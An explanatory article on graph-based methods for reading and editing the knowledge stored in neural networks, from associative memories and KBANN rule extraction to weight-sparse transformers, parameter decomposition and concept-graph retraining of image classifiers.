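# Graph-based interfaces for inspecting and editing knowledge in neural networks

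## What does it mean to edit a neural network through a graph?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in those chains over many examples until the outputs are good. What the network has learned is stored in millions or billions of these numbers, none of them labeled, so if it gives the wrong capital for a country, there is no line that a person could look up and correct. Graph-based interfaces try to make such corrections possible by showing part of the network as a diagram of named things and the links between them, letting a person change the diagram, and applying the change to the network.

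### Weights, activations and layers

Training sets a neural network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed when people use the network. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for one input. Changing a weight therefore affects every later use of the network, while changing an activation affects only a single run.

The computation proceeds in layers, steps that each take the activations of the step before and compute new ones. In a transformer, the kind of network behind present-day large language models, the input is a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position the network holds a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. Every transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that in "The capital of France is" the vector at "is" can pick up something from "France". The MLP layer (short for multilayer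 perceptron) processes each position separately, through many small units called neurons. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l),

where h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the MLP layer adds. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

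Researchers often treat a transformer's MLP layer as a memory that stores facts, and they interpret that memory in two ways. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) describes both using the formula MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_upᵀ · x), where W_up and W_down are weight matrices and f is a simple nonlinear function. On the per-neuron reading, each neuron has a key, which is a column of W_up that determines which inputs activate it, and a value, which is a column of W_down that it adds to the residual stream when active. On the per-layer reading, the key is the pattern of activation across all the neurons, and W_down as a whole maps that pattern to a value. An interface that labels individual neurons relies on the per-neuron reading.

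### Graphs of what a network has learned

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, which may have a direction, a label or a strength. A fact triple such as (France, capital, Paris) is a small graph in which the subject, "France", and the object, "Paris", are nodes, and the relation, "capital", labels the edge between them. In other graphs, the nodes are visual concepts, such as a wheel or a beak, or features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a recognisable property of the input.

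Drawings of a network's architecture are also graphs, but they show how the network computes rather than what it has learned. According to the survey of such tools in *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024), TensorBoard draws a model's computation down to single operations, and Netron draws it layer by layer. These drawings look the same before and after training. Standke, Steegmans and Van den Bussche include the weights by treating the network as a weighted graph, and they study logical query languages for it. Their graph represents the whole network, but none of its nodes stands for an entity such as France.

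Here, editing a network through a graph means changing what the network does by itself. Many systems instead connect a language model to an external knowledge graph, a database of fact triples that the model queries while it answers. *Overcoming the Impedance Mismatch* (2026) points out that such databases are easy to edit, unlike the overlapping representations inside a transformer. But editing the database leaves the network unchanged, so the old answer can return if someone disconnects the database.

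### The round-trip condition

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2022), in *Graph-based Neural Modules to Inspect Attention-based Architectures*, proposed a "two-way graph-based representation" of this sort without building one. A two-way mapping needs a pair of procedures. The first, R, reads a graph R(w) off the weights w. The second takes an edit e to the graph and carries it out as a change to the weights, which turns w into Wₑ(w). The two fit together if

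R(Wₑ(w)) = e(R(w)).

Editing the network and then reading a graph from it must give the same graph as reading the graph first and then editing that graph directly. The network's answers should also change where the edit e calls for a change, and its output for every other input x should stay the same: f(x; Wₑ(w)) = f(x; w), where w is the original weights and Wₑ(w) is the edited weights.

Each half is of little use without the other. If a program kept a file of labels beside the weights and R read only that file, the equation would hold, but the network would still answer "Paris" after any edit to the labels. Conversely, someone could retrain the network to give the new answer, and R might still return the old edge.

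The phrase "every other input" also leaves open which related facts should change. If someone moves the capital of France to Lyon, should the network still place the French parliament in Paris? Replacing one edge does not settle this, so whoever defines the edit has to decide. There is a more basic worry about R. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that in a neural network a fact "is not stored; it is enacted", meaning that no location holds it and that it exists only in what the network reliably does. If that is right, R has to summarise the network's behaviour rather than copy out a record, and the summary can omit things.

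### A memory in which the condition holds exactly

There is one simple network for which the whole condition holds. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, describe it as a step towards editing image generators: the linear associative memory, a single matrix W that stores pairs of vectors. Each pair consists of a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ.

Here kᵢᵀ is the key written as a row, so vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entries are the products of each number in the value with each number in the key. The keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 (kᵢᵀkᵢ = 1) and any two different keys are at right angles (kᵢᵀkⱼ = 0 when i ≠ j).

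Take two keys, k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) for "capital of France" and k₂ = (0.8, −0.6) for "capital of Italy". Their product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as required. Let Paris be the vector (1, 0), Rome (0, 1) and Lyon (1, 1). Storing the two true capitals gives a matrix W with first row (0.6, 0.8) and second row (0.8, −0.6). The reading procedure R multiplies W by each key and looks up which city the result matches:

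- Wk₁ = (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is Paris.
- Wk₂ = (0.48 − 0.48, 0.64 + 0.36) = (0, 1), which is Rome.

So R draws two edges, (France, capital, Paris) and (Italy, capital, Rome). Suppose a person replaces Paris with Lyon in the graph. To make the matching change to the weights, we add (v_new − v_old)k₁ᵀ to W, where v_new is Lyon and v_old is Paris. Their difference is (0, 1), so the first row of W stays the same and the second becomes (0.8 + 0.6, −0.6 + 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2). Reading the new matrix gives (1, 1) for France, which is Lyon. For Italy, the first entry is still 0 and the second is 1.12 − 0.12 = 1, which is still Rome, so the graph R draws from the new weights is identical to the edited graph.

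Both of the weights that changed are used to recall Rome, but the network still recalls it correctly because the change multiplied by Italy's key is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The two facts are stored in exactly the same weights, and the angle between their keys allows one to be edited without affecting the other.

The example is simplified in other ways too. R needed a list of keys and cities in advance, because the four numbers in W don't identify any country or city by name. The edit also changes the output for any input with a component along France's key. For an input made of half of each key, the output would shift by half the difference between Lyon and Paris. Finally, keys of N numbers can point in at most N directions at right angles to each other. Here N is 2, so a third country would need a key that overlaps at least one of the others. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective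 of Associative Memory* (2025) splits what such a memory returns into a signal term, which is the wanted value, and a noise term, which combines all the other values, each weighted by how far its key overlaps the one in use.

Keys do overlap in trained networks, so Bau and colleagues used an approximation. They change one layer to store the new value while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. Their interface has no graph. A user copies a rider's helmet from one generated picture, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and marks a few more horses' heads to show how far the rule should extend. About eight seconds later, the generator also puts hats on horses in new pictures. Meng and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by treating W_down as a linear associative memory, which they present as a hypothesis to test.

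### Four ways to tie a graph to a network

A graph is most closely tied to a network when someone builds the network so that its weights are the entries of the graph, or rewrites a trained network exactly as a sum of parts that a graph can display. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026), three large language models wrote the weights of small question-answering models without gradient-based training. When free to choose a structure, all three wrote facts as plain sentences ("Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly") and compiled each sentence into one row of a table. A person can edit such a model by changing a sentence and rebuilding the model, which makes a lasting change to the weights.

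Ok and Lee also measured how far an edit spreads. They removed 40 random lines, one at a time, from each of several models that Claude Opus 5.5 had written, and compared answers on 3,530 science questions. In the table models, removing a line changed between 0.5 and 1.8 answers on average. In two transformers that the same language model had written by hand, the averages were 4.8 and about 1,351. Much of the larger figure comes from a programming accident. That model's build script drew all its vector codes from one random stream, so removing a line shifted nearly every weight, and 4.8 is the fairer comparison. Two lines in the tables that assigned words to concepts, however, changed 23 and 30 answers, as one might expect when an edit alters a node and not just an edge. The table models keep most edits local, but they are less accurate. The best one answered 54.4% of these four-option questions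 correctly, compared with 82.1% for a small pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same kind of question.

One option for an existing network is a proxy model, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read in its place. *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a proxy whose nodes are visual concepts. It is trained by distillation, which means it learns to reproduce the predictions of the original image classifier. *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (2024) also lets people correct the graph of concepts for a class, then uses the corrected graph to guide further training of the network. The edit therefore changes the network's weights and lasts as long as they do. But nobody chooses which weights change, so the round-trip condition has to be checked after training. Even a proxy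 that matches the network's predictions may reach them in a different way.

Relabelling attaches names to a network's existing weights, so it needs no proxy. *LARQL*, an open-source program, does this for the MLP layers of language models. It turns the vectors that determine when a neuron responds into a searchable index, and the neurons' output vectors into edge labels. A query for "France" in a Gemma 3 model then lists Paris as the capital and French as the language. When a user inserts a new triple, the program assigns it a neuron slot and records the change in a patch, a separate file applied over the unchanged originals. The user can remove the patch or run a command that writes the change permanently into the W_down matrices of an ordinary model file. These examples come from the project's own documentation, not from a controlled test.

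Finally, a graph can describe the network's activity on a single prompt. Researchers run the prompt, record which features are active, and draw an attribution graph of how these influence one another and the output. Turning a feature up or down changes activations, and the effect ends with the run. The tool by Benz and colleagues offers both temporary and lasting changes, although it works with neurons and draws no attribution graph. A user can switch a neuron off, setting its activation to zero, or on, raising it to the largest activation in that layer. The same screen also offers methods that rewrite the weights. *SCAN* (2026) uses a single-prompt graph to guide an edit that is meant to persist. It builds an attribution graph for the prompt that brings out the old fact, using transcoders (trained substitutes for MLP layers that compute through a few active features at a time), and then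 edits selected vectors instead of a whole MLP weight matrix.

### Judging an edit

Researchers judge edits to a network's knowledge mainly by three criteria, whether or not the edits are made through a graph. Suppose again that someone has edited a network to give Lyon as the capital of France.

- Efficacy: the edit works on its own prompt. The network completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon".
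- Generalisation: it works on rewordings. "France has its capital in the city of" also yields "Lyon".
- Locality: it leaves unrelated answers alone. "The capital of Italy is" still yields "Rome".

The names vary between authors. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) lists other names for efficacy (reliability), generalisation (generality, paraphrase) and locality (specificity). Benz and colleagues use "specificity" for the requirement that only the target fact should change, but "locality" for the confinement of an edit to a small set of weights. The memory with two capitals shows why these need separate names, because the edit altered half the weights in the matrix but left the fact about Rome intact.

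An edited network can reproduce a new statement but fail on a paraphrase of it. Meng and colleagues tested edits on 10,000 records, each with a statement to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. They fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, on the new statement and limited how far any single weight could move. Accuracy was 92.3% on the inserted statements but 47.2% on the paraphrases, which suggests that the network had often learned only the original wording.

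Locality is the hardest of the three to test, because there are countless unrelated answers and any test samples only a few. Mazzia and colleagues define "drawdown" as the share of its test-set accuracy that a network loses through editing. Drawdown can be zero even when many answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. Something close to this happened in Ok and Lee's second hand-written transformer, where removing a line changed 38% of the answers on average but accuracy rose from 34.7% to 35.3%, which drawdown would count as a small improvement. The round-trip condition is stricter because it requires the answers themselves to stay the same.

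It is also stricter because all three criteria test only outputs, and none requires reading the network again after the edit. Benz and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 XL. Before any edit, the first trace of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace appeared among the network's top ten candidates at layer 39. After an edit that changed the answer to "Germany", that word was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit passed the efficacy test, but the network reached its new answer in a visibly different way. This is one fact in one model, but a graph that recorded where in the network an answer takes shape would have been wrong after the edit.

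## Can the graph and the weights be made to coincide?

A graph matches a network exactly if the network's weights are computed from the graph. Researchers did this in the early 1990s with graphs of logical rules, and it worked on small problems. But when the network is then trained on data, the weights change and the graph does not, so the two no longer match.

### From rules to weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a program that turns if-then rules into a neural network. The rules combine true-or-false statements, and no statement may depend on itself, so the rules form a graph without loops. Every element of that graph has a counterpart in the network. Given facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, final conclusions become output units, and each dependency becomes a weighted link.

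A unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and compares the total (its net input) with a threshold called the bias:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input − bias)).

The activation is close to 1 ("true") when the net input is well above the bias, and close to 0 ("false") when it is well below.

In a network that encodes the rule "A if B and C and not D", the links from B and C could each have a weight of 10, the link from D a weight of −10, and unit A a bias of 15. Other numbers would also work, as long as the bias falls between A's total input when the rule's conditions hold and its highest total input when they don't.

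- B and C are true and D is false: the net input is 20, which is 5 above the bias, and the activation is 0.993.
- Only B is true: the net input is 10, which is 5 below the bias, and the activation is 0.007.
- All three are true: the net input is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, and the activation is again 0.007.

An "or" needs only a lower bias. With a bias of 5, either of two links of weight 10 is enough to turn the unit on. When the alternatives have several conditions, each alternative needs its own hidden unit. Suppose A follows from B, C and D together, and also from D, E, F and G together. If all six links went straight into one unit, any weights that let both full sets turn the unit on would also let a mixture do so, either B, D, E and F or C, D and G. KBANN therefore rewrites such rules before it translates them.

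The network now gives exactly the same answers as the rules, and anyone who knows the scheme can read the rules back from the weights. Edits to the rules also translate into edits to the network. For example, changing "not D" to "D" means changing one weight from −10 to 10 and raising the bias to 25.

To prepare the network for training, KBANN then adds input units for facts that an expert considers relevant but the rules omit, puts links of weight zero between neighbouring levels of the graph, and shifts every weight by a small random amount. These changes don't alter the network's answers yet, but they allow training to correct the rules.

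### What training does to the rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tried this on promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme attaches to start the reading of a gene. Their starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required a promoter to have the right sequence in two regions, roughly 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, and to meet a "conformation" condition on the twist of the DNA. They tested the rules on 106 sequences, each 57 nucleotides (DNA letters) long, half of which were promoters. The rules were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters, and so classified only half of the sequences correctly.

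Training made the networks far more accurate, but it can weaken their match with the rules in two ways. Links that began near zero gain strength, and many weak links together can switch a unit on or off when no single one could. Units can also change meaning. If the rules lack a term that the task needs, training adapts an existing unit to represent it, and the unit keeps its old label. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that meanings usually stayed stable. Their method for extracting rules depends on this, because it takes its labels from the original rules.

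The obvious way to recover a rule is to list every set of incoming links strong enough to exceed a unit's bias. But the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of links, and even a limited search gave 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter task. Towell and Shavlik noticed that such lists often hide a much shorter rule of the form "any M of these N conditions". Their procedure looks for that form directly:

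1. Group a unit's incoming links by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete the groups that never decide whether the unit is active.
4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the biases.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify that to an M-of-N rule.

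One of their examples has seven links, four of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. Suppose the bias is 11. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is below the bias, while two strong links alone reach 12.2. The weak links never change the result, so the procedure deletes them and the unit becomes "2 of these 3".

In ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation), the M-of-N rules for promoters were significantly more accurate on unseen sequences than rules from the exhaustive search and from three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the trained networks. The rules were fairly short. The procedure drew nine rules from one network of about 3,000 links and dropped the conformation condition entirely. Some of the new rules accepted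 a partial match where the original rules required a perfect one. The accuracy advantage isn't general, because two of the rule-learning programs did just as well on a second DNA task, finding the points where cells cut out surplus sequence.

The extracted rules described the networks poorly where the networks made mistakes. They agreed with the promoter networks on 99% of the training examples, but on the few that a network got wrong, they gave the same answer only 10% of the time. Promoter recognition has just two possible answers, so the rules were usually right where the network was wrong. That helps if the rules are used as a classifier, but someone reading them to find the network's mistakes would see almost none of them in the graph.

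Towell and Shavlik also used artificial puzzles whose correct rules they knew, and started the networks from deliberately damaged versions of those rules. On the easier puzzle, the procedure recovered the exact rules from four of five damaged starts. On the harder one, it recovered them whenever the network learned the concept, but in seven of fifteen cases the network could not fit its training data. An ordinary network with no starting rules learned that puzzle reliably from 47% of the examples, so starting from a mistaken graph was worse there than starting without one.

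The loop from rules to network and back is therefore not a full two-way mapping. A person could edit the extracted rules and run KBANN on them again, but the new network would lack whatever the old one had stored in the links that extraction deleted. Extraction also averages weights and retrains biases, so the rules describe a modified copy of the trained network.

### A plan for attaching graphs to transformers

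M-of-N extraction works on networks that were initially built from rules, and transformers are not. Carvalho and colleagues proposed adding graphs to a transformer at selected "entry points", which are tensors (arrays of numbers) in the network's computation. They identified three candidates in the original encoder-decoder transformer, where an encoder processes the input and a decoder produces the output: the encoder's representation of the input as the decoder receives it, the result of attention inside the encoder, and the result of attention inside the decoder.

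At each entry point, a graph neural network (a network designed to work on nodes and edges) would decode the tensor into a graph. An arbitrary tensor need not correspond to any sensible graph, so they suggest adding an auxiliary loss to the main network's training, a second penalty that signals when the encoder has failed to produce a valid graph. The combined objective would look something like

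L = L_task + λ · L_graph,

where λ sets how much accuracy on the task the designer is willing to trade for a tensor that decodes cleanly. Their first aim was to find a version of this constraint that does not significantly reduce performance.

Such a decoder needs example graphs to learn from. Carvalho and colleagues suggest building them from the prompt's concepts and grammatical structure, with names from existing linguistic databases such as WordNet. As an alternative, they consider variational graph autoencoders, in which one part would produce a graph-like embedding and another would try to reconstruct the model's original input from it. The training signal would then come from the input itself. This would work only if the tensor lays out concepts smoothly, with related ones near each other, which they say is not guaranteed. A method with no supervision might also produce graphs too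 obscure to use.

The most demanding part of the plan is that editing the graph should change the encoder's weights and affect the output, ideally in a way that suggests cause and effect. But the first planned graphs are local, meaning each describes the network's state on a single input, while the encoder's weights are used for every input. The paper offers no procedure for turning a correction to one such graph into a change of weights.

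Its list of foreseen difficulties is long:

- A large model may behave like many smaller models, perhaps one for each task, so a graph read on one task could mislead people about another.
- Similar skills may rely on different parts of the network. Adding numbers written as digits might not use the same parts as adding numbers written as words.
- The nodes need names from some vocabulary, and it is unclear how the meanings in that vocabulary would carry over to the network's own representations.
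- A complete graph could be too large to read, while graphs at several levels of detail need consistent names.
- Two almost identical prompts should not produce very different graphs at the same entry point.
- The module that draws the graph is itself a neural network, and someone has to check that it can be trusted.

Carvalho and colleagues hoped to keep these modules small enough to audit, which is one reason they preferred graphs to plain-language explanations. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that an auxiliary loss can keep a tensor graph-like, or of what the trade-offs would be.

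### Training a transformer with few connections

A developer can train a network with so few connections that its weights are themselves a readable graph, rather than add a graph to a dense network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and kept fewer weights as training went on, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

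In the resulting graph, a node is a single neuron, an attention channel (one number in the vectors that attention uses), or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. Deleting an edge is therefore the same operation as setting a weight to zero, and the equation in the round-trip condition holds trivially for the bare graph. It remains uncertain whether the names people give the nodes are right, and whether an edge affects only the behaviour that someone has in mind.

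Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could still do the task to a fixed standard with every other node frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. When they froze only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

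The clearest circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string of text in the code. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and only 9 belong to this circuit. Deleting all four could therefore disturb other behaviour through the remaining 32. Some nodes, but not all, had the same meaning across the whole of the training data.

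Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to predict one bracket when two are needed. This happened even in the full model with nothing removed, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error in the sparse model. These results are better evidence for the circuit than its diagram, which the researchers simplified by hand, removing redundant parts and rescaling others to compensate. The six channels in the final account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit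 without already knowing the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of individual weights in one of these sparse code models, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had their own explanation, far more than in the dense models. This gives some support to treating an edge as a unit of meaning, as a graph editor would need to do.

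Most people who want to edit a network already have a dense one, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" between the two. Before each attention and MLP step, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting text. The first measures the translation error in both directions. The other two penalise differences between the dense model's output probabilities and those of hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other.

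A person can then change a node in the sparse model and send the change across the bridge. In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and shifted one sparse channel to the value it has for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", which should end in a colon. The effect was in the right direction but weaker. Both tests used four-layer models and changed activations, leaving the dense model's weights unchanged. The sparse model is also a proxy for the dense one, and only the proxy's weights match the graph exactly.

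### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition leaves the original network in place and divides its weights into components that add up to it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* was the first of three papers in this line, and it writes the requirement as

Σ P_c = θ*,

where θ* stands for all the weights of the trained network and each P_c is a component of the same size. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also points out that this sum is not enough, because the components could add up correctly and still have nothing to do with how the network works.

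The memory with two capitals shows why. Its matrix had the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If we split it by row, one component holds the first row with zeros below, and the other holds the second row with zeros above. The first component is exactly the fact about Paris and the second is the fact about Rome, so a person can edit either fact separately. Given the key for France, the Rome component returns zero, and we can delete it without changing the answer. We could also split the matrix by column. The two components would still add up to the original, but for France they return (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, −0.48), which have to be added to give the answer, so neither component is a fact that a person could edit on its own.

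Decomposition methods therefore look for simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the earlier method enforces this by using gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then running the network again with only the sum of the k most important components. Training then adjusts the components until this reduced network gives the same output as the full one. The estimate is a weak point because gradients are an unreliable guide to importance in some circuits. The approach also assumes, roughly, that separate mechanisms add together in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* found this approximately true of the networks it studied but left it as an empirical question for non-toy networks.

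There is a subtler way for a decomposition to go wrong. Suppose two components contain large weights that cancel each other out. The sum is still correct, and removing both does no harm, so a test that removes all the unneeded components at once would pass them. Remove just one, however, and the output changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* guards against this by weakening the unneeded components in random combinations. The successor published in April 2026 by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, deliberately searches for the combinations that do the most damage. If A(x) is the set of components that matter for input x, the aim is that

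f(x; Σ_{c∈S} P_c) ≈ f(x; θ*)

for every set S that contains A(x). In other words, the components in A(x) must be enough whatever happens to the rest.

Bushnaq and colleagues build their components from smaller pieces, each belonging to one weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Each piece has the same form as a stored fact in the associative memory. It responds to one direction in its input, V_c, and writes one direction to its output, U_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. A remainder term, Δ, is the difference between the real matrix and the sum of the pieces. The training objective penalises a large remainder, the use of many pieces, and changes in the output when pieces are removed, both at random and adversarially.

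They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier methods of this family had dealt with toy models or a single layer of a small language model. They report that the pieces are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and that the method is less prone to splitting one mechanism into several near-duplicates. The method also works on attention. One piece in the second layer responds to certain forms of the verb "to be", and together with another piece it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Pieces like these typically spread over several attention heads, so a graph with one node per head would have missed them.

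Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs whose nodes are parts of the weights, to show how those parts work together on a given input. Changing a node therefore makes a lasting edit to the model, with no translation step. However, the edit affects every input that uses that part of the weights, while the graph shows only one. They respond that explanations that survive adversarial removal should combine across inputs into a description of the whole network. They also edited the model by hand, rewriting the part of its computation involved in predicting emotions. They describe the result as predictable and offer it as a proof of concept. A single edit in a small model shows that such changes are possible, but not how often they would succeed or how much they would affect the rest of the model's behavior.

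### The price of an exact match

It is easy to make a graph that matches a network exactly, because any network is already a graph of its own weights. It is hard to make one that a person can also follow. Towell and Shavlik observed that the only way to limit how extracted rules will differ from a network of reasonable complexity is to copy a unit and all its links, but a full copy is no easier to read than the network.

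KBANN's main limitation is scope. The promoter rules lost no significant accuracy, but the method needs a roughly correct set of rules before training starts, and nobody has such a set for everything a language model does. The hand-written table models of science facts described earlier use no trained network, and they were much less accurate than a small pretrained model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Better methods could remove part of this overhead, but part comes from hardware. Graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense matrix multiplication and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues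 conclude that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both ability and readability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Parameter decomposition does not reduce the network's ability, since the network still runs on its original weights. So far, this line of work has only reached models of up to 67 million parameters. The components and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, but the claim that a handful of components explains a given answer is approximate and has to be tested.

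Even a graph made of the real weights can be hard to read. In the sparse transformers, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they were active, so labeling them only as "on" or "off" would leave part of their role unexplained. Gao and colleagues' circuits passed a stricter check, called causal scrubbing, on some tasks but not all. This check tests whether performance stays the same when one activation of a node is swapped for another that supposedly means the same thing.

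## Can edits to a graph of visual concepts change an image classifier?

Most image classifiers have dense weights that don't correspond to a readable graph, but a person can edit one indirectly by changing a graph of the visual parts it relies on and retraining it to follow the changed graph. Laurent Itti's group at the University of Southern California developed this idea as the Human-Neural Network Interface (HNI), first in 2021 and later in a longer manuscript, *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks*. In tests, classifiers improved by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points on the classes that people edited. The edits may not have caused the improvement, because every edit also involves retraining on correctly labeled images.

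### From image patches to a class graph

HNI makes one structural concept graph for each class that a person wants to inspect, such as "school bus". The nodes are visual concepts, which are groups of similar image patches, and the edges are relations between them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 50 to 100 images of the class. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that most raise the classifier's score for a class, helps to exclude the background.
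2. Cut the remaining regions into patches with a segmentation program.
3. Run each patch through the classifier, record its activations at one layer, and cluster the patches with similar activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept, represented by its average activations.
4. Rank the candidates by their influence on the classifier's score for the class, and make the top four the nodes.
5. Join every pair of nodes with edges in both directions. Each edge carries the positions of the two patches and a trainable number for how strongly one concept depends on the other.

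The concepts don't need names, because a person can look at the patches and recognise, for example, a wheel. Some of the top four concepts are background despite the first step. One classifier's graph for "school bus" included a patch of foliage, and its graph for "zebra" included a patch of grass, probably because the training photographs often showed buses near trees and zebras on grassland.

The numbers on the edges come from a proxy model, in this case a graph neural network. For each new image, HNI compares the patches with the average activations of every class's concepts. A patch that is close enough counts as a match, and a blank node stands in for a concept with no match, so the image yields a small graph for each class. The proxy then updates every node from its neighbours, layer by layer. Leaving out the positions, which also travel along the edges, the update is

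new fᵢ = W₁fᵢ + Σⱼ eⱼᵢ W₂fⱼ,

where fᵢ is the vector at node i, W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, and eⱼᵢ is the strength of the edge from node j to node i. Each class has its own edge strengths. A small conventional network turns the results into class probabilities, and training pushes these towards the classifier's own. HNI then keeps only the important edges and displays the graph.

### From an edited graph to new weights

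The person sees the four chosen concepts along with the next 21 in the ranking, and picks the best four of the 25. They can also add or remove edges. The graph for "cheetah", for example, had an edge between the body and the tail, whose relative positions change as the animal moves. HNI applies the changes to the graphs of all the training images. Checking one class takes about a minute.

HNI next trains a new graph network on the edited graphs, using the correct labels as targets instead of the original classifier's outputs. The new network is therefore a separate classifier rather than a proxy for the original. It covers only the edited classes and serves as a teacher.

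The final step is distillation with two teachers. The graph teacher supplies probabilities for the edited classes, and a frozen copy of the original classifier supplies them for all the others. The student starts with the original classifier's weights, which are free to change. Its target for class c is

p_c = P · g_c if c is an edited class,

p_c = o_c if it is not,

where g_c is the graph teacher's probability, o_c is the frozen copy's probability, and P is the sum of o_c over the edited classes. Multiplying by P makes the combined targets add up to 1.

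Take a picture of an ambulance and three classes, of which someone has edited "ambulance" and "fire engine" but not "taxi". The frozen copy wrongly favours "fire engine":

| | Ambulance | Fire engine | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy (o) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Graph teacher (g) | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Combined target (p) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Here P is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, so the target for "ambulance" is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The student learns to swap its first two answers and to leave "taxi" alone. (In *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, the printed formula for P adds up the graph teacher's probabilities instead. That sum is always 1 and would make these targets total 1.2, so it is presumably a misprint.)

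The formula protects the unedited classes, but it also limits what an edit can do. If the frozen copy had given "taxi" 0.90, the graph teacher would have had only 0.10 to divide between the two edited classes. An edit can therefore resolve confusion among the edited classes but can do little about confusion between them and the rest.

The student also trains on the correct labels. The full loss is

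L = 2.5 · L_soft + L_hard,

where L_soft measures the distance from the combined targets and L_hard the distance from the true label. In HNI's tests of concept edits, both terms use the student's ordinary probabilities, so together they have the same effect as a single target, (2.5p + label) / 3.5. For the ambulance picture, that raises the target from 0.60 to (1.5 + 1) / 3.5, or about 0.71. More than a quarter of the student's target therefore comes straight from the label, and the graph teacher learned from the same kind of labels beforehand.

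The retrained classifier can directly replace the original because both have the same structure. Training the graph teacher took about an hour of computing, and distillation took about two.

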